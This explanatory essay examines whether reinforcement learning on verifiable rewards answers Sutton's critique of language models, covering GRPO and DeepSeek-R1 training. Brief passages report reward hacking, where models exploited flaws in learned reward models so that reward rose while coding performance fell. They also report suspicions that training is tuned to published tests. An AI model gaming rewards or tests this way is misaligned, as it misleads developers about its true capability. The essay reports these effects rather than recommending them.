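# Does reinforcement learning on checkable rewards answer the charge that language models do not learn from experience?

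## What the critics mean by learning from experience

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models from enormous amounts of human writing, and several leading researchers think this is the wrong foundation for an intelligent machine. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning. His complaint, the experiential-learning critique, is that language models learn from records of what people said, whereas an intelligent agent learns by acting and seeing what happens. Since late 2024, AI companies have added a stage of training in which a model attempts large numbers of problems and a program checks the results. Many people in the field think this stage answers Sutton. Whether it does depends on what he means by experience, and some researchers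 who share his doubts have different reasons for them.

### Tokens, weights and rewards

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-3 picks each token from a list of about 50,000 and GPT-4 from about 100,000, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). The choice depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the program. Ord puts GPT-4's at about a trillion. Training changes the weights. In pretraining, the first phase, the training software has the model predict the next token in a real document, then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It does this for trillions of tokens. The model's prior is the knowledge and habits it has at the end of this phase.

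In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of actions instead of from documents. David Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, adapting its behaviour to what happens when it interacts with its environment. The learner, or agent, takes an action, observes what follows, and at some point receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability. For a language model, the possible actions are tokens, and the weights determine the policy. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model makes a complete attempt at a task, and a verifier (a program, a proof checker or a judge) scores only the final result. The training software then adjusts the weights so that attempts like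 the successful ones become more likely.

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described an agent as having more than a policy and a reward. He listed four parts. Besides the policy, an agent has a perception component, which works out what situation it is in. Its value function is a learned estimate of how well things will end. When a chess player takes a piece, for example, her estimate rises long before the game is over, and that rise reinforces the move. Its transition model consists of its beliefs about what will follow from its actions. Sutton's example was Patel's knowledge of how to travel from California to Edmonton. He said that an agent builds its transition model from everything it observes, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of that.

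Experience here means the stream of observations, actions and rewards that continues throughout the agent's life and from which all four parts learn. Knowledge consists of claims about this stream, such as what will happen after a given action, so the agent can test each claim by seeing what happens next. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes Sutton illustrating the point with a video of an infant who crawls around a play area and examines his toys. The infant learns how to move his hand by trying movements and seeing what happens, without anyone showing him the correct one.

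### No goal, no ground truth, no prior

Sutton argues that pretraining teaches a language model to predict what a person would say, because each example consists of a situation and what a person did in it. He told Patel that this is different from predicting what will happen, which is the job of a model of the world. He also sees no goal in a text predictor, and he follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was the goal. Sutton disagreed because the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts, so its predictions change nothing in the world.

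Sutton argues that without a goal, nothing a language model says counts as right, and the model has no ground truth against which to check a belief. Reinforcement learning has a ground truth, since the right action is the one that earns reward. An agent that learns a transition model has one too, because it can compare its predictions with what happens next. Sutton therefore rejects the usual defence of pretraining, that imitation gives a model a good prior from which reinforcement learning can start. A prior is a first guess at the truth, so in his view a framework that defines no truth cannot provide one.

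Sutton counts something as a prediction only if the learner adjusts when it turns out wrong. Patel objected that a model in pretraining does this, since it predicts the next token and is corrected when the actual token differs. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model ought to say, which is an action and not a prediction of how the world will respond. Patel pointed out that a model can give a sensible answer when asked what a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it will answer, but said that nothing in the model changes if the user then replies differently.

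Patel also gave the example of a model that notices partway through a mathematics problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. This did not persuade Sutton either. His response seems slightly at odds with the definition he and Silver had published, because they note in a footnote that an agent may adapt without changing its weights, by using information in its current input. But they specify feedback from the environment, and a model that rereads its own working has received none. Read that way, the two positions are compatible.

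The argument holds up fairly well as an account of pretraining, but its last step assumes that training includes no reward, and outcome-based reinforcement learning adds one. Sutton himself said that once a reward defines the right action, people can supply prior knowledge and the learner can check it. A pretrained model that then attempts problems whose answers a verifier checks seems to fit that description. Patel builds his reply on this point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He agrees that what a person was likely to say is not ground truth, but argues that what matters is whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. He points to models that have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written working applications from scratch, and he thinks nobody could have trained a model to do these things by reinforcement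 learning alone.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel about Universe, an early OpenAI project on which he tried to build an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that knows nothing and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Karpathy says today's computer-using agents work because their builders start from a language model. This is one engineer's recollection, not a controlled comparison, but it explains why the defenders regard the prior as a practical necessity.

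Sutton's second objection to starting from human knowledge is a generalisation from history. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in what people know. He conceded to Patel that starting with human knowledge and adding the scalable method later is not bad in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked in to the human-knowledge approach. The favourite example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which started from human games of Go and was already better than any human player. Its successor AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better still. This shows that a system can go further without human knowledge, but not that a system which starts from it gets stuck below human level. Patel accepts roughly this much, and expects the eventual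 successors of language models to look like what Sutton has in mind.

### Four conditions

Silver and Sutton propose what to build next, and their paper gives a more usable standard than the interview does. They divide the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, agents such as AlphaZero taught themselves through huge amounts of play, but only in closed problems with a single, exactly defined reward. In the era of human data, AI gained breadth, because text covers nearly every subject, but lost the ability to discover things for itself. The era of experience should combine that breadth with the ability to discover. They say its agents will differ from the language models of the human-data era in four ways.

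A language model typically works in short episodes in which a user asks something, the model responds, and little or nothing carries over. Silver and Sutton expect agents to have a continuous stream of experience instead, lasting months or years, in which they adapt as they go and pursue distant goals. One of their examples is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices and revises its advice as trends emerge. A single step may bring no benefit, or even a short-term loss, and still serve the goal.

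Silver and Sutton expect agents' actions and observations to be grounded in the environment. A model that only exchanges text with a user acts through a channel that people have set up for it and that no animal has. Grounded action means running code and observing what it does, operating a computer through its ordinary interface, or directing a telescope or a robotic arm. Silver and Sutton see this change as already under way in coding and computer use. The Decoder's article *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* adds the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, whose underlying model learned by reinforcement on browsing and reasoning tasks.

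Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure the effects of an action. In human prejudgement, by contrast, an expert decides whether the agent's proposed action is good before anyone has tried it. Much of the training that made chatbots helpful works this way: people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits the agent, since it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. People can still supply grounded rewards. If someone eats a cake made from the agent's recipe and reports that it was good, the report is grounded because it measures a consequence, whereas a pastry chef who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be exam results.

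Finally, agents will plan and reason about experience. Silver and Sutton accept that a model which writes out a chain of reasoning can in principle carry out any computation, but they worry that reasoning learned from people will include their mistakes. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. They say people moved past each stage by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas. They would have the agent learn a world model, meaning a transition model, and plan with it. A health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate would change after a suggestion to join a gym, compare that with the predicted effect of recommending a podcast, and correct the model when the data came in.

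These four features make a good test for any training method, but Silver and Sutton present them as features they expect of the coming era, so a system may lack one and still learn by trial and error under their own definition. The condition on reward is also less clear-cut than it looks when the task has a known answer. A verifier that compares a model's result with a stored solution measures something real, the correctness of the result, without anyone having to judge the attempt. Yet a person usually supplied the stored solution, and Silver and Sutton warn elsewhere in the paper that a model trained to match human experts' answers may inherit their errors. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters a great deal for questions on which the experts could be wrong.

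### Mathematics and the empirical world

The critics disagree about the new training, and Sutton's own position on it is not entirely consistent. His paper with Silver opens by suggesting that the move to experience "may have already started", even for language models, and gives two signs of it. One is AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem-proving system that Silver helped build, which generated most of its training material by interacting with a proof checker. The other is work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a model given the right incentives developed advanced problem-solving strategies without being explicitly taught them. Both are cases of reinforcement learning on checkable results, and Silver and Sutton cite both with approval.

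In the September interview, Patel asked Sutton about the same kind of system. Patel said models had won olympiad gold medals, so they surely had the goal of getting mathematics problems right, and he asked why the method shouldn't be extended to other domains. Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that its makers have "in some way" given it that goal. But he said "the math problems are different", because working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is a matter of computation, while the empirical world has to be learned. He called the mathematical case "more like standard planning", in which an agent already knows the effect of each move and searches for a good sequence.

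The rules of a proof system fix what follows from each step, so a program with enough time can explore the consequences without observing anything outside the rules. But it cannot calculate from agreed rules how a particular client will respond to a proposal or whether a new alloy will crack in the cold, so someone has to try it and observe the result. The underlying idea is what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any training phase to cover in advance.

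If an olympiad model has a goal, as this concession allows, the argument from the missing goal no longer applies to it, nor does the argument that its prior is a prior of nothing. The remaining objection is that the model has learned to search well in a domain with known rules but has learned little about what happens when one acts in the world. This objection is narrower, and evidence can bear on it. Sutton did not discuss the many cases between mathematics and acting in the world, such as software. Software follows fixed rules, as mathematics does, but a model that runs its code in an unfamiliar system gets back error messages that it could not have worked out beforehand, and Silver and Sutton count such feedback as a step towards grounded observation.

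Sutton's more recent statements do not make clear how he would classify outcome-based training. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his June 2026 argument that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. Outcome-based training does evaluate outputs, but the evaluation comes from outside the model and usually stops when training ends. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* gives his estimate that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a milder verdict than his remark to Patel that they start "in the wrong place".

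### Three separate complaints

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: whether the new training is learning from experience at all, whether it is efficient enough, and whether what is learned extends far enough beyond the training tasks. The answers can differ. A learner might acquire a skill by trial and error but need far too many trials, or it might need only a few trials but fail at anything slightly different.

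Sutton's objection is about the kind of experience a model gets. In his second, more sympathetic account of Sutton's view, Patel applies it to reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, calling the environments "human furnished playgrounds" that people build to teach skills they have chosen. On this reading, a model trained with a verifier does act and see results, but in a world that people prepared for it. A defender can answer that a child's classroom is also a prepared world. Patel made a similar argument in the interview, and Sutton replied that formal schooling is an exception, since squirrels don't go to school, and that nobody should base a theory of learning on it.

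Karpathy rejects much of Sutton's standard, and his own complaint is about efficiency. He thinks animals are a poor guide because so much of their ability comes from evolution. A zebra, for example, runs within minutes of its birth, without any reinforcement learning. He doubts that people use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks at all. He also grants that the new training lets a model discover solutions that no person might have found, which pure imitation could not do. His objection is that the model makes hundreds of attempts, gets one score for each, and has that score applied to every step of the attempt. He described this to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw", but added that earlier methods were much worse.

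Ord has a similar worry. He estimates that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. He notes that this information is a ceiling on what the model could learn, and that the model may learn less. In a separate paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues from OpenAI's benchmark data that further gains from reinforcement learning will soon become impractically expensive. He does not deny its successes but suspects that they are deep and narrow, which brings him close to the question of reach.

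Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is the critic most associated with that question. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because their developers collect every existing competition problem and then create more. He suspects that companies also design training tasks with the published tests in mind, which would help explain why a model can score very well and then, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce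 a second bug and later bring back the first.

Sutskever considers poor generalisation a more fundamental fault than inefficiency. He said a good value function would make reinforcement learning faster, but that anything one can do with it one can also do without it, more slowly. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that continued scaling will keep bringing improvements, but "something important" will still be missing.

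Sutton agrees with him here, but for a different reason. He told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, will find a solution to the problems the model trains on, but that nothing in it favours a solution that carries over to new problems. When Patel answered that coding models were steadily learning to write programs in ways that developers prefer, where many different programs would work, Sutton credited the researchers, who adjust the system until it generalises.

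## How pass-or-fail rewards train a reasoning model

Sutton's concession about mathematics depends on a reward that marks some actions as right. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, this reward is usually one number per attempt, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training software uses this number to adjust billions of weights. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In that paper's version, a model earns the reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct.

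### One training step

The software first draws a task from a stored collection, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The model writes several complete attempts at it. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so some may reach the right answer when others don't. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the stored one. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against a set of tests instead.

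The software then gives each attempt an advantage, a number that measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and the tokens in the worse attempts less probable. The updated model then attempts newly drawn tasks.

The model learns from text it wrote itself rather than from worked solutions, and the stored answer is used only to grade that text.

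### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat the prompt as the agent's situation and the whole response as its action. This gives the objective

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,o)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $q$ for a question, $o$ for an output the model writes in response, and $R(q,o)$ for its reward. The policy $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ responds to $q$ with $o$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions and outputs. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $J$ is the share of attempts that succeed.

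To raise $J$, the software needs its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. The difficulty is that the checker is an ordinary program, and nobody can differentiate "the answer equals 12" with respect to a weight. The policy gradient gets around this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(q,o)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big]$$

In this formula $o_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $o_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable at that point. The formula works because the weights affect how probable each output is but not what reward it would earn. So the software can sample some outputs, calculate how to make each one more probable, and multiply the result by its reward, without any information about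 how the checker works.

Pretraining uses the same term, but with tokens from real documents and no reward multiplier. With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula as it stands amounts to running the pretraining update on the model's own correct attempts and ignoring the wrong ones. This partly explains why the two sides disagree about the same procedure. The update is computed as it would be for imitation, but the model is imitating its own attempts, and only those that earned a reward.

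The plain formula is noisy, because a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of the average, and failed attempts do not directly change the model. Researchers improve it by replacing the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, usually an estimate of how well the model tends to do on that question. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so the baseline's effect on the gradient averages to zero. A failed attempt then has a negative advantage, so the update makes that attempt less probable.

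### Scoring each attempt against its group

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, takes its baseline from a value function, which a second model learns while the first one trains. Lambert and colleagues used PPO for Tülu 3. The second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory. Its estimates are also hard to get right, because they must be accurate at every token but the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the second model and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question as the baseline. GRPO therefore trains a model without a value function, which Sutton counts among the four parts of an agent.

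For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 12, and two of them end in 12. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. Taken together, the two positive numbers and the six negative ones cancel out.

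The software applies +1.73 to every token of a correct attempt, including any false start the model later abandoned. It applies −0.58 to every token of a wrong attempt, including any sound steps before the mistake. A correct attempt gets a larger value when fewer attempts are correct. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65.

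Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes GRPO as a technique in which the model scores its own attempts. This is a little misleading when the reward is verifiable, because a program scores each attempt and the model's other attempts only supply the average score it is compared with.

The full objective adds some safeguards:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\Big],\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

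$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ of output $i$, and $L_i$ is the average contribution over the whole output. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the weights the model had when it wrote the output. The software needs this correction because it updates the weights several times between rounds of outputs. When DeepSeek later trained its R1 models, each round produced 8,192 outputs, which the software split into 16 batches with one update each. By the last batch, the weights had changed 15 times since the model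 wrote the outputs.

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where researchers choose $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a token in a correct attempt more than 1.2 times as probable as when the model wrote it does not increase the objective any further. This limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the model. Dividing by $|o_i|$, the number of tokens in the output, stops long attempts from outweighing short ones. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

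*DeepSeekMath* reports results for a model with 7 billion weights that had already learned from worked solutions. After GRPO, with 64 attempts per question, its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also improved on Chinese mathematics tests that the reinforcement learning questions did not target. The rewards came from a trained reward model, not a program that checked answers, so these results support GRPO but do not show how well it works with pass-or-fail rewards.

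### Tasks that teach the model nothing

If all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The reward then gives the software no reason to change the weights. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group contains both successes and failures as

$$1-\mu^{N}-(1-\mu)^{N}$$

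where $\mu$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $N$ is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, a task the model solves a quarter of the time produces a useful group about 90% of the time. For a task it solves once in a hundred attempts, the figure is about 8%, and for one it solves once in a thousand it is below 1%. Doubling the group to 16 raises the one-in-a-hundred case only to about 15%. The same limit applies to tasks that are too easy, since a model that succeeds 99 times in a hundred also gets a useful group only 8% of the time.

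The model therefore learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Karpathy's web-browsing agent was an extreme case because it rarely succeeded. What the model can do before this training thus determines where learning can start. Trainers can give the model more to learn from by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty or by giving partial credit, though partial credit requires someone to decide what counts as progress.

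A group can also contain a success but no example of a rarer method that works. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, nearly always by one method, but succeeds by a different method in 2% of its attempts. By the formula of Plyusov and colleagues, about three in four groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers but no example of the rarer method. The update then strengthens the common method, and the rarer one can become less probable even as the model's overall success rate rises. Plyusov and colleagues reduced this effect by weakening the updates from groups in which most attempts succeed. On a 7-billion-weight model, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

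### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first results under the name RLVR were modest. Lambert and colleagues applied it as the last stage of training, after the models had learned from example answers and from comparisons between answers. RLVR raised their 8-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, but their 70-billion-weight model, which had little room to improve, stayed at 93.5%. They also found that average scores fell sharply when training moved a model too far from its starting point.

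Two months later DeepSeek reported a much larger effect. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens with no further training. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They skipped the usual stage in which a model learns from example answers, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would restrict what the model explored. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

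Their reward had two parts of equal weight. The model earned the accuracy reward by giving the right final answer to a mathematics problem, choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question, or writing code that passed its tests. It earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between markers before giving the answer. Because the two are added together, a group of answers that are all wrong can still teach the model about format, though not about mathematics. The training questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with programming problems. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. They also did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks, because they had found that large-scale training with one leads to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward to score well without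 doing the task.

Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 198 hours on 512 chips. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy was light, and the software replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move far from its starting point.

The researchers followed R1-Zero's progress most closely on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with numerical answers. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 90%. Because these figures compare the same model before and after one kind of training, they are unusually good evidence that reinforcement learning caused the gain.

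The AIME 2024 scores are imperfect evidence, because the exam took place before DeepSeek stopped collecting pretraining data in July of that year, so the data may have included its questions. Guo and colleagues removed passages that matched the test questions, but they acknowledge their filter could not catch paraphrases. China's 2024 national high-school mathematics olympiad took place after the cut-off. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, a chat model DeepSeek built from the same base by ordinary methods, scored 43.2%. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

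R1-Zero's solutions also grew much longer during training, and its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold, although the researchers gave no reward for length or for checking one's work. Under this kind of reward, any habit that makes a correct answer more likely tends to become more common, because it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues regard this as a form of reflection that emerged at a particular stage, but a higher length limit might also explain the timing. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change.

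How much the model discovered for itself also depends on its pretraining text. Guo and colleagues say this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including much written-out reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then find and strengthen the good ones. During reinforcement learning, nobody taught R1-Zero to check its work, but its pretraining text certainly included examples of people doing so. Whether the training created an ability or made an existing one reliable is a separate dispute.

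### What R1 added

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese in a single solution, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek-R1, the version the company released for general use, had a longer training process.

The team first collected correct R1-Zero solutions and had people rewrite some in a more natural style, then used a language model to rewrite others the same way. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with the earlier rule-based rewards and one for keeping to a single language. The resulting model generated solutions to many more problems, and the team kept the correct ones. They added material on writing, translation and other subjects, which brought the total to about 800,000 examples for another round of training. The last stage was 1,700 more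 steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400 steps, the team used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety alongside the rules. Guo and colleagues kept that period short because longer training on the learned rewards led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

The table gives scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each of its four training stages. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and ArenaHard uses another AI model to judge open-ended answers.

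| Test | R1-Zero | Rewritten examples | First reinforcement learning stage | 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
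| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1 became far better at following instructions and at programming contests, but it never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad and GPQA Diamond. A supporter of Sutton could cite this as a small case of human knowledge holding a system back, and Guo and colleagues say that learning from human-provided answers may hinder a model's exploration. But the comparison is not clean, because R1 also had a different amount of reinforcement learning and different goals. R1-Zero also began with trillions of tokens of human text, so the result concerns only the human examples used at one stage, not the prior as a whole.

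Accounts differ on how R1's own experience reached the final model. Guo and colleagues say that they went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base for the round with 800,000 examples. If so, everything learned in the first reinforcement learning stage passed to the final R1 as text to imitate, and only the last 1,700 steps acted on its weights directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the round as continuing from the model that the first stage produced.

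*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the work in September 2025. Nature Asia's summary repeats the two models' mathematics scores, 77.9% and 79.8%, and lists limits that the researchers acknowledge, including sensitivity to the wording of prompts and a lack of clear improvement in software engineering. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because the tests for a large program take a long time to run, which explains that result.

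### Changes to the recipe by 2026

Plyusov and colleagues report that most current RLVR systems still score each attempt relative to its group, although many now use variants of GRPO. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews the main variants. His own experiments used one or a few chips, so he relies on developers' reports for the large training runs.

DAPO, a variant from 2025, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, because they are uninformative, and samples others until the batch is full. It also lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster when they appear in a successful attempt. Its developers reported that it took half as many steps to beat the AIME score of a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way as the larger R1-Zero.

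Another variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias towards long answers. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore drift towards long wrong answers, and longer solutions under GRPO are not always a sign of better reasoning. It is hard to say how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length came from this effect, because *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective without that division.

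GSPO replaces the token-by-token ratio with a single ratio for the whole output. Verma says this prevents a kind of training collapse in models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token.

On-policy distillation departs further from pass-or-fail rewards. The model still writes its own attempts, but a stronger model supplies the feedback by showing how probable it would have made each token. According to Verma, the developers of the Qwen models reported reaching a leading mathematics score this way with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. Verma turned to it after reinforcement learning failed to teach his 14-billion-weight model to fix bugs in full-sized software projects. It helps with tasks the model never solves, because the feedback does not depend on success. But by Sutton's standard it gives up what made the new training promising,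 since the model learns what a stronger model would have written instead of whether its own attempt worked.

### What the companies have not published

Public interest in this kind of training began with OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that results improved both with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the reward rules, the training tasks or the number of attempts. Guo and colleagues had to leave o1's size and design blank when they compared it with R1. R1 and o1 scored almost the same on AIME, 79.8% and 79.2%, but similar scores do not show that the companies used the same method.

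This secrecy was already normal. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, had released the data from its later stages of training. The secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude from the strongest systems. DeepSeek's results let readers compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for o1, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its improvement over earlier models came from trial and error and how much from better pretraining, better data or more computing when answering.

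## How much information a pass-or-fail reward carries

After a group of attempts, the training software has a lot of text but only one score for each attempt. Karpathy thinks the scores provide far too little information for the amount of work. In October 2025 he described to Patel a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, trying several approaches in each. The software checks the answers and finds three right and 97 wrong. It then makes every token in the three right attempts more probable, including the tokens in mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would review it to decide which parts had gone well.

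Karpathy makes two complaints. One is that a single score cannot show which steps earned it, which is the problem of credit assignment. The other is that the score contains very little information, and we can calculate how little.

### Surprise, measured in bits

A message is informative to the extent that the receiver could not have predicted it. Information theory measures this in bits. An outcome that had probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it happens, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, one pass-or-fail score carries on average

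$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This average is the entropy of the score. The table gives it for four success rates.

| Success rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A pass-or-fail score carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time. When the model nearly always fails, another failure adds little information. The same is true of another success when the model nearly always succeeds, and Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who want to raise a model's reliability above the 99% that many practical uses require.

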